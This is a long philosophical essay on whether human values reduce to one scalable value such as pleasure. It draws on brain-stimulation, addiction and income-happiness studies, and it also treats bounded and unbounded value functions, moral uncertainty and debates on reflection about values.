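In brain stimulation experiments, subjects receive a real reward. In 1954, James Olds and Peter Milner at McGill University put electrodes into the brains of rats and let them switch on a weak current by pressing a lever. When the electrode was in the septal area, near the front of the brain, rats pressed the lever often. One averaged 742 presses an hour while the lever worked and almost none when it didn't. Newspapers and textbooks soon called such regions pleasure centres.

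In an experiment Aryeh Routtenberg and Janet Lindy reported in 1965, rats could get food for only one hour a day, by pressing a lever. The experimenters then added a second lever that delivered brain stimulation during the same hour. Some rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, spent so much of the hour on stimulation that they would have starved. Rats with electrodes in the septal area still got enough to eat.

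The one-hour limit matters a great deal. In 1964, Elliot Valenstein and Bernard Beer had reported on rats that could stimulate themselves at any time for days, with food always available. These rats pressed the lever a lot but went on eating and sleeping. The effort required also matters. In 1981, Steven Hursh and Benjamin Natelson had rats press levers for both food and stimulation, and gradually raised the number of presses each required. The rats favoured stimulation when both took few presses, but as the number rose they cut back sharply on stimulation and kept working for food. If stimulation had lexical priority, they would have done the opposite. So even the starving rats may not have valued the current above their lives. An animal that responds to whatever attracts it most at the moment can starve under a one-hour limit without having compared stimulation with survival.

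The psychiatrist Robert Heath implanted electrodes of this kind in a few patients at Tulane University in New Orleans, in experiments that no ethics board would now approve. In 1963 he described two men who carried devices with several buttons, each connected to a different part of the brain. One, who had narcolepsy, mostly pressed the button for the septal area. He said it felt as if he were building up to an orgasm, but he never reached one, and the frequent pressing sometimes left him frustrated. The other man most often pressed a button that was far from the most pleasant. It made him feel as if he were about to remember something, and he kept pressing because he could never quite grasp the memory.

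Heath's most notorious patient, known as B-19, was a young gay man whose sexual orientation Heath was trying to change. In 1972 Heath reported that the man had stimulated himself as many as 1,500 times in a single session, felt overwhelming euphoria, and protested when the staff disconnected him. This is weak evidence that he would have chosen a universe of orgasmium, because Heath had a strong interest in the result and the man gave up little by stimulating himself, since the session offered him nothing else to do.

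In 1986, Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a patient who did lose a great deal. She was a middle-aged woman with chronic pain, and surgeons had placed an electrode in her thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, so that she could relieve the pain herself. The stimulation also aroused her sexually. At her worst she used it all day and neglected her hygiene and her family. She developed an ulcer on the fingertip she used to turn the dial, and she tampered with the device to make the current stronger. She continued even though the stimulation sometimes caused an abnormally fast heartbeat. At times she begged her family to limit her access to the stimulator, but soon demanded it back.

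Her behaviour alone does not show whether she valued pleasure more than her family, and hers is only one case. She put the stimulator before her family, but she also asked them to take it away. An observer could say that she valued stimulation above everything and gave it up in moments of weakness, or that she valued her family and could not resist the current. Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that no record of her actions could decide between these descriptions without some assumption about which actions were mistakes.

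### Wanting and liking

Brain research gives some reason to prefer the second description. Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan, distinguishes wanting a reward from liking it. Liking is the pleasure of having it. Wanting, in his sense, is a pull towards the reward and anything that signals it, and a person can feel this pull while believing the reward isn't worth having. He and his colleagues have found that the two depend on partly separate brain systems. Wanting relies heavily on dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between brain cells, while liking depends on a few small areas that respond to the brain's own opioids, among other chemicals.

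Berridge needed to measure how much an animal likes a reward without relying on how hard it works to get it. Rats, like human babies, lick their lips when they taste something sweet and gape at something bitter, so he counted these reactions. In 1989 he and colleagues destroyed almost all the dopamine in some rats' brains. The rats no longer sought food and would have starved without tube feeding, but they still licked their lips when the experimenters put sugar in their mouths. They seemed to like the sugar as much as before, but had lost the motivation to get it.

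Two years later, Berridge and Valenstein studied the reverse, using electrodes in the hypothalamus that made rats eat greedily. Rats will also press levers for this kind of stimulation. Rats lick their lips when food tastes good, but the current didn't make them do so more often, and they showed somewhat more signs of dislike. In a 2020 study, Shelley Warlow, Erin Naffziger and Berridge used laser light to activate cells in a rat's amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion, whenever the rat touched a rod that gave electric shocks. Rats became so attracted to the rod that they kept returning to touch it, even though it hurt them.

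Lip-licking measures only how much an animal likes a taste. Brain stimulation might produce some other pleasure that facial reactions don't reveal, and Berridge doesn't claim that these reactions show conscious pleasure. So his experiments can't rule out that Olds and Milner's rats felt something good. But they do show that an animal can work very hard for something without liking it more, and even for something painful, which undermines the main reason for calling the stimulated regions pleasure centres.

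Heath's patients fit this account. The man who kept trying to recall a memory got little pleasure from the button he pressed most. Berridge has argued that B-19's electrode may also have produced mostly desire, including a desire to press the button again, and less pleasure than readers of Heath's reports tend to assume. Portenoy's patient seems to have felt pleasure and compulsion together, so it is hard to tell which kept her turning the dial.

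Compulsive behaviour may therefore not reveal a value, even when it looks just like the pursuit of one. By David Lewis's standard, Portenoy's patient did not value the current when she begged for help, because she then wanted to be rid of her desire for it. The alien, by contrast, has thought about orgasmium, endorses his wish for it, and would deliberately give that wish to a machine.

The distinction between wanting and liking also weakens an argument against pleasure as a dominant value. If these electrodes produced more wanting than liking, then neither the rats nor the patients were tested with extreme pleasure. Someone could still claim that people would give up everything for enough real pleasure, since nobody has yet offered them that much.

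### Choosing something else

Addiction is the most common example of a single pleasure that seems to crowd out everything else, and some animal studies support this. In 1978, Thomas Aigner and Robert Balster let rhesus monkeys choose between food and an injection of cocaine every 15 minutes for eight days. The monkeys chose cocaine almost every time and lost weight. In 1985, Michael Bozarth and Roy Wise gave rats unlimited access to cocaine or heroin. After a month, about 90% of the rats on cocaine had died, compared with 36% of those on heroin.

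Bozarth and Wise's rats lived alone in small cages with little to do except take the drug. In 2007, Magalie Lenoir and colleagues offered rats a choice between intravenous cocaine and water sweetened with saccharin, which has no calories, and 94% of the rats preferred the sweet water. Higher doses of cocaine did not reverse the preference, and most rats with a long history of heavy cocaine use also switched to saccharin when it became available.

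Part of this preference comes from timing. Sweetness arrives at once, while an injection takes several seconds to reach the brain, and later work from the same laboratory found that rats chose cocaine more often when the experimenters delayed the sweet reward. Marco Venniro and colleagues found something similar in 2018 with social contact as the reward. Rats that had learned to take methamphetamine or heroin nearly always chose a lever that opened a door to another rat over one that gave the drug. They returned to the drug if the wait for company was long enough, or if the experimenters punished them for choosing it. Rats with a drug habit thus still trade one reward against another, and how they trade depends on delay and punishment.

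People also choose other rewards over drugs. In 2000, Carl Hart and colleagues at Columbia University studied experienced crack cocaine users, who repeatedly chose between a dose of cocaine and five dollars, paid either in cash or as a voucher for goods. The users often took the alternative, especially when the dose was small, and they gave up cocaine for cash more often than for vouchers. Cash is an imperfect test because a user can spend it on cocaine later. But users sometimes chose vouchers too, and anyone for whom the drug had lexical priority would have taken every dose.

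The most striking human evidence comes from American soldiers who became addicted to heroin in Vietnam, where it was cheap and easy to get. The sociologist Lee Robins found that only about 5% of them became addicted again in the first year after their return. At home heroin was harder to get, and they had families and jobs again. Other addicts relapse far more often, and many of these soldiers had probably used heroin mainly to get through the war. Still, a person can spend months organising his life around a drug and then largely lose interest in it. Someone who saw only his behaviour in Vietnam might have concluded that he valued heroin above everything else.

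Someone who gives up a dose for five dollars, or a habit for his family, doesn't rank the drug's pleasure above every amount of everything else. The drug may be exceptionally attractive when little else is available, as a lever is to an animal in a bare cage. None of this shows that addicts can stop whenever they like, or that they suffer any less.

### One brain and a universe of them

Suppose somebody offered the alien Nozick's machine. A human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms, and the ordinary matter in the observable universe weighs roughly 10⁵³ kilograms. Even if his brain became pure orgasmium in the tank, it would make up only about one part in 10⁵³ of that matter. At the invented weight of 1,000,000, that is worth about 10⁻⁴⁷ to him, while his ordinary human values are worth up to 1. So he would decide as a human does and would probably refuse. He would also have another reason to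 refuse, since he couldn't do anything from inside a tank to bring about a universe of orgasmium. Every survey would correctly class him among the majority who want more from life than pleasure, but would miss that he wants a universe of orgasmium most.

The evidence against pleasure as a dominant value is reasonably strong, but it covers only the pleasure of a single person, either the respondent or somebody like Boris. Rowland's survey suggests that few people care about pleasure alone, and the choices of Hart's volunteers suggest that people would give up even a very intense pleasure for enough of something else. People who would sacrifice their friends, their work and the truth for any increase in their own pleasure must be very rare, if they exist at all.

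Someone can refuse the machine and still have one value that dominates when resources are vast, because that kind of dominance requires only a small value per unit. In the inequality wD < v, refusal puts an upper limit on the value of a unit of pleasure, but that value can still be above zero. Suppose contact with reality is worth 1 to someone and the machine offers her 100 extra units of pleasure. If she refuses, a unit must be worth less than 0.01 to her. The agent who valued each unit spent on happy beings at 0.0001 would refuse too, and with a million units of resources she would spend almost everything on happy beings.

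There is some sign that many people give pleasure at least some weight. Fewer than 10% of Rowland's respondents chose the machine for Boris when it offered no extra pleasure, compared with 55% of Weijers's when it offered a great deal. The comparison is rough because the two groups differed in other ways. With only two data points, we also can't tell whether the share choosing the machine would keep rising or level off if it offered still more pleasure.

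Watching one person get more and more pleasure wouldn't settle this either, because a brain can feel only so much and eventually tires or adapts, so her pleasure would level off whatever she valued. Someone who had had enough pleasure herself might still think a billionth blissful life as good as the first, or she might see no point in the extra lives. As with Greenberg's imaginary worlds, a survey could begin to separate these attitudes only by varying the scale, for instance by asking people to divide galaxies of different sizes between real lives and happier ones in machines.

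## Which human values keep growing as resources grow?

The second argument in *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* rests on Dai's conjecture that few human values are scalable. If modest resources satisfy most of our many values, the few scalable ones will determine what our descendants do with a galaxy. Dai assumes that humanity survives and avoids a Malthusian future, in which the population grows until nobody has anything to spare.

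"Modest" can be put in numbers. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts of power, and the Sun gives off about twenty trillion times as much. Everyone alive could use a thousand times as much energy as they do now, and the total would be one part in twenty billion of the Sun's output. Moorhouse and MacAskill count 20 billion galaxies that our descendants could affect, which at 100 billion stars each makes 2 × 10²¹ stars. If energy use is a good measure of what they need, health, comfort, music and time with friends would take up almost none of this. The doubtful premise is that using the rest would keep serving some human value better.

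### Candidates

A comment under Dai's post lists seven human values that might scale with resources: safety, self-replication, power, life extension, being first, exploration and compassion. People could devote endless resources to some of these without serving them much better.

Safety can keep using more resources, but each further precaution adds less than the one before, because nobody's chance of survival can exceed 100%. The commenter says we would prefer the universe to contain no source of danger at all. A civilisation that cared only about safety might use every star it had to lower a tiny risk further, whereas one that also valued something with no upper limit would stop much earlier. Safety isn't simple either, because a description of it has to include whatever people want to keep safe.

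The wish to go on living also has no obvious end. Turchin and Denkenberger's *Literature Review* describes Stuart Armstrong's example of a person who doesn't want to live past a hundred, yet every year wants to live until the next. Whether her desire levels off depends on which of these wishes counts. Even someone who wanted to live for ever would use resources slowly, since a human body runs on about 100 watts. If the Sun's whole mass could be converted into usable energy, it would keep one person alive for more than 10³⁷ years.

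Most people want power for what they can do with it, so it is usually not a terminal value. Someone who wanted to rule for its own sake could want the entire universe, but that desire would give him no reason to prefer one kind of universe to another once he ruled it.

Turchin and Denkenberger report Robin Hanson's view that most of the values people profess are rationalisations that hide a wish for higher status. Some evidence suggests that people care a great deal about rank. In 1998, Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked people whether they would rather earn $50,000 while others earned $25,000, or $100,000 while others earned $200,000, and about half chose the smaller income. But only one person can be first, however many galaxies there are. Rivals could use vast resources competing for that position without creating any more top ranks.

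Another commenter thought curiosity could scale endlessly, until people gave up their individuality to compute more efficiently. There will always be more facts to learn, but hardly anyone wants to know every digit of π. The scalable value would therefore have to be *interesting* knowledge, and a definition of "interesting" may be as long as Frankena's list. Discovery also seems to have steeply diminishing returns. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. And a civilisation needs to discover something only once, so filling a second galaxy with copies of the same libraries would add no knowledge.

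The commenter suggested that some people would happily fill the universe with their own grandchildren, a desire that natural selection might be expected to produce. Most people in rich countries, however, want two or three children and have fewer, although they could feed many more than their ancestors could. For most people, then, the desire levels off very early. But if a small minority lacked this limit and passed the trait on, their descendants would eventually outnumber everyone else's, which is the Malthusian future that Dai set aside.

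Compassion includes both a wish to relieve suffering and a wish for there to be more happy beings. The first is fully met when nobody suffers, although preventing suffering across 20 billion galaxies might be a very large task. The second has no such end point. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola et al., 2022) found that people tend to think it good to create new happy people. It also found that people care about average welfare as well as the total. Someone who cared only about the average would see no value in adding a second galaxy as happy as the first.

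Pleasure scales in the same way, as long as the person cares about it wherever it occurs. Her brain limits her own pleasure, unless she is willing to become a different kind of mind. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that nobody knows how good experience could be for minds larger and more interconnected than ours.

The number of happy beings, or the amount of pleasure they feel, is the strongest candidate for a value that keeps growing with resources. It is a simple value if pleasure is all that matters in a life, but not if a good life needs most of the things on Frankena's list. Its simplicity also depends on whether identical experiences each count. Someone who thinks the millionth identical moment of bliss adds nothing will run out of new simple experiences quite soon, because only so many patterns have short descriptions. To make good use of a galaxy, she would have to fill it with complicated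 lives that differ from one another.

### More money

Most evidence on whether people can have enough concerns money. In 2010, Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton analysed about 450,000 answers to an American survey and found that day-to-day happiness stopped rising at a household income of about $75,000. In 2021, Matthew Killingsworth found no such plateau when he asked 33,391 employed Americans, through their phones at random moments, how they felt. Happiness rose with the logarithm of income, so each doubling of income went with roughly the same increase in happiness, even well above $75,000.

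Killingsworth and Kahneman then worked together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. In *Income and emotional well-being* (2023), they found that happiness stopped rising at an income of around $100,000, but only among the unhappiest fifth or so of people. Among the happiest 30%, happiness rose faster above that income. They concluded that the 2010 questions had been too easy to answer positively, so the answers showed degrees of unhappiness but hardly any differences among happy people.

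In 2024 Killingsworth added data on the very rich. People with fortunes in the millions or billions rated their life satisfaction between 5.5 and 6 out of 7 on average, against about 4.6 for people earning around $100,000. The rich who answer surveys may not be typical, and a cheerful temperament may help people make money. But a study of Swedish lottery winners by Erik Lindqvist and colleagues (2020) found that large prizes raised life satisfaction for more than a decade, so money probably causes some of the difference.

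These studies count against the idea that people are satiated at a comfortable middle-class income, but the effect is small. In the 2023 paper, median happiness at $250,000 was only about five points higher on a 100-point scale than at $15,000, or roughly 1.2 points for each doubling of income. If someone who earns $250,000 scores 65 and the trend continues, she will reach 100 after about 28 more doublings, at an income of around $90 trillion a year, which is most of what the world produces. Her happiness might keep rising after that, but the survey couldn't record it because the scale stops at 100.

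There is no reason to expect the trend to last even that long. Money buys things other people make, and often higher status among them, so the happiness of a rich person in a poor world is weak evidence about a world in which everyone owns a galaxy. Even if the trend did last, a person's own happiness would be a poor use of galaxies. Multiplying her resources by 10²⁰ adds only about 46 to their natural logarithm, while a value that grows in proportion to resources becomes 10²⁰ times as large.

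### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

Evidence about how people value large numbers of other beings is even harder to interpret. In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked Americans how much they would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. People told that this would save 2,000 birds offered $80 on average, those told 20,000 offered $78, and those told 200,000 offered $88. Kahneman suggested that people picture one exhausted bird soaked in oil and offer a sum based on how that image makes them feel.

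The economist Richard Carson objected that the survey also gave the three figures as percentages of the bird population, all about 2% or less, so respondents may reasonably have treated them as much the same. Most of the other surveys he reviewed found that people would pay more for a larger amount of a good, though the increase in what they pay is seldom proportional.

Proportions strongly affected how people valued saving lives in an experiment by David Fetherstonhaugh, Paul Slovic and colleagues (1997). They asked participants how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. For a disease that killed 15,000 people a year, the median answer was 9,000. For one that killed 290,000, it was 100,000. If people really valued lives this way, saving a given number would matter less as the population grew, and nothing that one civilisation did would matter much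 in a big enough universe.

Such answers are more likely to show that people's feelings stop responding to the number than that their concern for others levels off. Taken literally, the average answers about birds imply that someone who had paid to save the first 2,000 would pay nothing for the next 18,000, which is implausibly early for concern to level off. Christopher Hsee and Yuval Rottenstreich found in 2004 that people who saw appealing pictures of pandas offered about the same to save four as to save one. When dots stood for the pandas, people offered roughly twice as much for four. Four is easy to imagine, so the pictures must have drawn attention away from the number.

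Even offering twice as much for four times as many lives is less than proportional, and a donor's budget also limits what she can offer. These experiments therefore show neither that people value each additional life equally nor that they stop caring at some point. Income studies cover a large part of the range of human incomes, but none of these experiments comes close to the scale of galaxies. A civilisation in 20 billion galaxies could contain more than 10³⁰ people.

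### Straight lines and ceilings

The experiments can't settle how human values behave at that scale, but we can still ask which answers would be coherent. Moorhouse and MacAskill classify moral views by how the best achievable value grows with resources. They assign 0 to human extinction with no worthwhile successor and 1 to a "best feasible future", one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. They use gambles to define the values in between, so a future is worth 0.5 if it is as good as a 50-50 chance of extinction or the best feasible future. A future worth more than 0.5 is "mostly great". They mainly ask which views are "fussy", meaning that hardly any futures count as mostly great unless people deliberately aim at the best ones.

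On a linear view, the purest form of scalable value, twice the resources can produce twice the value, without limit. A perfect civilisation that filled only the Milky Way would therefore achieve one part in 20 billion of the possible value. How the resources are used also matters. Each region contributes to the total independently, so some arrangement of matter yields the most value per unit, and the best future repeats it as often as possible. The arrangement might be a whole planet with a long history, or a moment of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. Moorhouse and MacAskill think a few arrangements are probably far better than nearly all the others, just as a few cities are far larger than most. Even if the value is complex, the ideal universe consists of copies, so its description need not be much longer than that of one copy.

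The main objection to linear views is that they are fanatical. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live free and wonderfully happy lives, on Earth or elsewhere in the solar system, with almost no suffering. A linear view implies that it would be better to give this up for a gamble with a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and extinction otherwise. Wilkinson raises a different problem in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*. For some probability distributions, very large values are likely enough that the average is undefined. He argues that our evidence about the future supports such a distribution. If so, no real option is ever better than another on a view that adds up value and ranks options by the expected total.

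Value could also grow faster than resources, or more slowly but without limit. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the first very implausible, and they set the second aside as less plausible and fussier than views with a ceiling. The second deserves more attention because the income studies found that pattern. Suppose that value is the natural logarithm of one plus the number of star systems used well. A single star system then gives only 0.7, the Milky Way about 25, and all 20 billion galaxies about 49, so our galaxy alone is enough for a mostly great future.

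A ceiling seems to be the obvious way to avoid fanaticism, but the effect depends on what the ceiling applies to. On the most natural version, it applies to the value of the whole universe. The universe is probably far larger than the part we can see, and may contain a vast number of other civilisations. Our own contribution would then be a tiny step along a very long curve, and a short stretch of a smooth curve is almost straight. For example, let the universe's value be

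V = G/(1 + G),

where G is the amount of good in it and humanity could add at most 1. If nobody else exists, using half our resources gets us two-thirds of the value we could add. If others have already produced a million units of good, half our resources gets us 50.00003% of it. A person who sincerely believed that value has an upper limit would then have to act as if it had none, and would inherit both the fussiness and the fanaticism of a linear view.

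This step doesn't work for every curve. If V = 1 − e^(−G), half our resources gets us 62% of the value we could add, whether others have produced nothing or a million units. The good that already exists reduces the value of everything we can add by the same factor, so the shape of the curve stays the same. A stretch of a curve looks straight only if it is short compared with the distance over which the curve bends, and on this curve that distance doesn't grow with the universe. So someone who wants a ceiling on the value of the universe can avoid acting as if her values were linear, but only with a rather special formula that bends at about the scale of what humanity can do.

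Alternatively, the ceiling may apply only to the difference that humanity makes. This fits the intuition that a common-sense utopia is nearly as good as things need to be, provided the ceiling is low enough for us to approach it. But on such views, a plan that is plainly worse for the universe can rank higher. Suppose that a distant civilisation is equally likely to fill no galaxies or ten with good lives, and we can't influence which. We could fill ten ourselves in either case, for a total of 10 or 20. Or we could adopt a plan that fills 21 if the others fill none and 1 if they fill ten, for a total of 21 or 11. The second plan is better for the universe, because its best outcome is 21 rather than 20 and its worst is 11 rather than 10. But if humanity's contribution stops counting beyond ten galaxies, the first plan is worth 10 and the second only 5.5, the average of 10 and 1. Ranking the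 first plan higher violates a principle of decision theory called stochastic dominance.

The objection is much stronger against a theory of what makes the universe better than against ordinary wants. A person who wants friends wants friendships of her own, not a large total of friendship in the universe, and nobody expects to use that want to rank universes impartially. Most of the values on Frankena's list can level off in this way when people want them for their own lives.

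Views that cap how much humanity's difference can matter also need a way to combine goods and bads. They can apply one levelling curve to the goods and another to the bads, then add the results, or they can subtract the bads from the goods and apply a single curve to what is left. These methods can rank futures differently. If every curve is x/(1 + |x|), with bads counted as negative, the separate method ranks a future with 5 units of good and no bad above one with 10 units of good and 1 of bad, while the joint method reverses that ranking.

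| | 10 good, 1 bad | 5 good, 0 bad |
|---|---|---|
| Counted separately | 0.91 − 0.50 = 0.41 | 0.83 |
| Counted jointly | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Moorhouse and MacAskill find it more natural to count goods and bads separately, but a tiny proportion of bads can then greatly reduce a civilisation's score. Suppose a common-sense utopia in one star system gets halfway to the ceiling, and an equal amount of misery gets halfway to the floor. A civilisation that fills 2 × 10²¹ star systems with good lives and one with misery then scores no more than about 0.5. If misery counts for more than happiness, or has no floor, even less misery would reduce the score that much. On such a view, good things are satiable and preventing suffering is the scalable value, so a person who thought she had no dominant value might have this one. A floor would limit its influence, but near the floor, a little more happiness would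 justify a vast amount of additional misery.

Joint counting is the only version that Moorhouse and MacAskill find easygoing, since a future with a good deal of suffering can still be mostly great. They object that a very small change can greatly affect how good the whole is. A million galaxies of happiness and a million of equal misery cancel out, so together they are no better than extinction. Adding one common-sense utopia around a single star makes the total as good as that utopia alone. If the view sets no lower limit on value, it may also favour extinction, because a small risk of a terrible future outweighs a large chance of a wonderful one. If it does set a limit, then in a world already close to it, the view would favour risking making things immensely worse for an even chance of putting them right.

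### A mere suspicion

Nobody can be sure which of these curves describes their values, so people may have to act while giving some credence to several. Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate this with three utilitarian views that rate four futures as follows. The view in the last column counts goods and bads jointly.

| Future | Unbounded | Bounded above and below | Bounded above only |
|---|---|---|---|
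| Best feasible | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

If we give the three views equal credence, the common-sense utopia averages about 0.53, so it is worth slightly more than an even chance of the best feasible future. But this average assumes that the difference in value between extinction and the best feasible future is the same on all three views. A value function has no natural unit, so multiplying any column by a positive number doesn't change which choices are best on that view.

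Moorhouse and MacAskill argue against this choice of scale. In the 1920s astronomers learned that the universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Someone who set the top of her scale at the best feasible future would then have had to give the unbounded view less than a billionth of its former weight in choices about things of a known size. It would be absurd for that view to lose nearly all its influence because there was more to gain.

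They find it more plausible to compare the views in pairs. The unbounded view and the view with only a ceiling seem to rate bads the same way, since both treat twice as much suffering as twice as bad. The two bounded views seem to rate goods the same way. Making the worst future −10,000 in the first column, as it is in the third, requires multiplying the whole first column by 10,000. The best feasible future is then worth 10,000 on the unbounded view and 1 on the other two. Scaling the views so that their ratings typically vary by the same amount across possible futures also gives the unbounded view more weight on the upside than the bounded ones. Moorhouse and MacAskill tentatively conclude that unbounded views should determine most choices between options that are all better than extinction.

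They compare a safe option, which gives a 90% chance of common-sense utopia and a 5% chance each of the best future and extinction, with a risky one that gives a 70% chance of the best future, 20% of extinction and 10% of dystopia. Someone might split her credence between only the unbounded view and the one with both a ceiling and a floor. If dystopia is the worst feasible future, then on the original scale she should choose the risky option when her credence in the unbounded view is above about 24%. Multiplying the first column by 10,000 lowers that threshold to about one in 32,000, so even a slight suspicion that she has a scalable value is enough for that value to determine her choice.

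The same thing can happen to somebody who is unsure of her own wants. Suppose that the agent in the two-value example doesn't know whether each unit spent on happy beings is worth 0.0001 to her or nothing, and gives the former a probability p. Her expected utility is

x/(1 + x) + 0.0001py.

Doubt therefore has the same effect as a smaller constant. At p = 1% she devotes the first 999 units to friendship, and at one in a million the first 99,999. Choosing a different scale makes little difference. If she has a million units and adjusts the two hypotheses so that each has the same range from worst to best, she still devotes about 99% of her resources to happy beings at p = 1%. Friendship needs so few resources that almost everything is left over on either scale. Scale matters much more when she must risk her friendships to win the million units.

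These calculations rank options by their expected value across the views one finds credible. Riedener (2015) defends this rule from axioms. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, notes that the rule is fanatical in the same way as ordinary expected value theory, and considers ceilings on value, attitudes to risk and the choice of scale as possible remedies. *Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty* accepts the fanaticism, arguing that a one-in-a-googolplex chance of infinite value on an unbounded view outranks 50,000 units of value on any other, however little credence one gives the unbounded view. That comparison assumes that a unit means the same thing on both views, so someone who gives each view the same range need not accept it.

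Suspicions can also cancel out. If a person thinks a universe full of happy machines is as likely to be slightly bad as slightly good, the expected constant is zero and she has no reason to make one. It would be bad on some views, such as that of the environmentalists Moorhouse and MacAskill mention, who might want most of the cosmos kept as a nature preserve. More often the two suspicions will differ a little in strength, and how the galaxies are used will depend on which is stronger.

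A person could instead treat her conflicting hypotheses about her values as delegates who bargain, so that none wins merely because the stakes would be enormous if it were true. The delegate for friendship would insist on keeping her friends safe and give up distant galaxies in return. In a discussion of *value uncertainty and the singleton scenario*, a post about how to act when unsure of one's utility function, a participant asks whether the difficulties with bargaining are a reason to go back to maximising expected utility. Bargaining would protect her from staking her whole life on a suspicion, but the delegate for happy beings would still get the galaxies, because no other delegate has much use for them.

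## Would reflection reduce many values to one?

A person who, given enough resources, would spend nearly all of them on happy beings can still value friendship for its own sake. Some people make the more radical claim that friendship was never one of her values. They think that after enough reflection she would see it as a habit, or as a means to happiness.

Cold Takes' *Defending One Dimensional Ethics* defends dominance without this further claim. It argues that a modest benefit to enough people "can swamp all other ethical considerations", but recommends this reasoning only for some decisions, such as giving to charity. The essay's imaginary opponent objects that ethics is a complex set of partly incompatible intuitions with no master system. He may be right, but one of those intuitions could still outweigh the others when enough people would benefit.

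### The evolutionary argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, gave the forum's standard argument for many values in *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007). Biologists measure an organism's success by its inclusive genetic fitness, roughly how many copies of its genes it gets into later generations through its own offspring or its relatives'. Yudkowsky points out that nobody had an explicit concept of this before the twentieth century. People enjoy sex even when they use condoms, because the pleasure doesn't depend on whether sex can produce a child.

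Natural selection can't plan ahead; it keeps whatever genes did well in the past. An ancestor who cared only about fitness would have had to work out how each meal, quarrel and friendship would affect the number of her descendants, decades before she could see the results. Genes that gave our ancestors a taste for sugar, a fear of heights and a love of their children achieved much the same with far less thought. So selection for fitness alone produced many desires, none of which is a desire for fitness.

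The argument refutes the idea that people secretly want to maximise their fitness. It is weaker against hedonism, because evolution might have made pleasure the only thing people want for its own sake, and then attached it to sugar, safety and children. Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson considered this possibility in 1998 and argued that a parent who directly wants her child to be safe will protect it more reliably than one who wants only the pleasure of believing it safe. Berridge's experiments also count against the idea that pleasure is the only motivator, since his rats worked hard for rewards they didn't seem to like.

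### Values or mere behaviour?

In 2011, drawing on posts by Scott Alexander, then writing on LessWrong as Yvain, Dai accepted that evolution had given people many motives but questioned whether all of them were values. He suggested that our actual values may be those we would endorse in reflective equilibrium, the state a person reaches after adjusting her intuitions and principles until they fit together. If so, he saw no particular reason to expect our values to be complex. Much of what we do could be mere behaviour that we would discard on reflection, as a person with Tourette's syndrome would discard his tendency to curse at random. This goes further than Dai's 2010 post, which allowed that all our values were real but suggested that most of them might matter little in the far future.

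A commenter called cousin_it asked whether Dai would really discard boredom, sympathy for other people, or the wish not to have an outside agent optimise him too hard. Without boredom, a person might be content with one perfect moment repeated for ever. Dai replied that he might discard boredom, and that he sometimes wished he got bored less easily. When he asked himself why endless repetition put him off, he found an aversion to things that are too easy, which perhaps came only from a wish to signal that he liked a challenge. He didn't want to base his preferences on that. The longer he thought about the other two values, the less clear it became why he would keep them.

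Dai then shifted the burden of proof. He thought a person starts with intuitions and has to make preferences out of them, so she needs a reason to create each value, not a reason to get rid of it. This rule strongly favours simplicity, but applied strictly it rules out every terminal value, pleasure as well as boredom, because people want a terminal value for no further reason. Dai's account of his own motives is also a plausible story like those Nisbett and Wilson's subjects told about the stockings.

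In another discussion, someone remarked that most people there would gladly lose the evolved tendency to feel most motivated when they have an enemy to fear and hate. Shulman asked whether this meant losing their special care for family, friends and lovers too. He thought giving up large parts of one's personality for practical benefits could be a real trade-off.

*Disentangling Our Terminal and Instrumental Values* describes two extremes between which a person has to choose. She could endorse every random influence that ever shaped her choices. Or she could see herself as a product of natural selection, aim to keep succeeding by its standard, and reject as an error everything about her that won't help her descendants. The second option would leave her with a single value, close to the one that Yudkowsky said nobody was born with. So even if reflection did reduce a person's values to one,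 that value might not be pleasure.

### How unlikely is simplicity?

One commenter thought that Dai should not treat simple values as a serious possibility without strong evidence. The commenter argued that very few possible values are simple, and that an agent would have simple values only if somebody had built it around an explicit goal, whereas human beings have "accidental complexity in every joint". Expecting everything in a brain to reduce to a short summary, the commenter said, is like expecting the air in a room to gather in one corner and form a grid. Dai answered that some of the complexity is plainly irrelevant to what we value, such as exactly how easily some people get addicted to gambling, and that somebody still had to show that much of the rest was relevant. Another participant doubted that simplicity is rare, since much of mathematics is simple.

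The counting argument works well for brains but less well for the values people would hold after reflection. Hutter's rule that a computation cannot add much information to its input limits how much complexity reflection can add to a person's intuitions, but not how much it can remove. Reflection might simplify values the way cooling orders air, which won't form a grid at room temperature but freezes into crystals if it gets cold enough. Whether it does depends on what people do when their intuitions conflict, and nobody can learn that by counting possible values.

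A later commenter thought that people mostly settle such conflicts by ranking their desires, without deleting any. He approved of reading funny websites, but less than he approved of writing his novel, and he would gladly read them once the novel was well under way. If he is right, thorough reflection could leave every item on Frankena's list in place. It might still rank one far above the rest, which would make a person like the alien but not like a simple hedonist.

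Some desires may also be hard to give up because people use them to judge whether to give them up. A commenter gave the examples of wanting varied experiences and wanting to protect loved ones. A person who considers giving up her desire for variety still has that desire when she imagines the monotonous future, so she dislikes it. Someone replied that many beliefs are hard to give up for the same reason, which is little reason to keep them. That reply assumes that values, like beliefs, can be false. Even if this resistance doesn't justify a desire, it makes the desire more likely to survive, though not certain to, as Dai's readiness to part with boredom shows.

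### Which hedonism?

Someone who does settle on happiness still has many decisions to make, and a commenter listed several. If a computer runs the same blissful mind twice, does that count once or twice? Could a machine become ten times as valuable by storing a larger number in the register that records its pleasure? If we gradually strip a valuable mind of its memory and intelligence, when does its pleasure stop counting? Should we maximise the total or the average, and what should we do if the universe is infinite? Different answers lead to very different futures. Dai replied that such questions make every set of values complex, so they give no reason to think that human values are more complex than a pleasure maximiser's.

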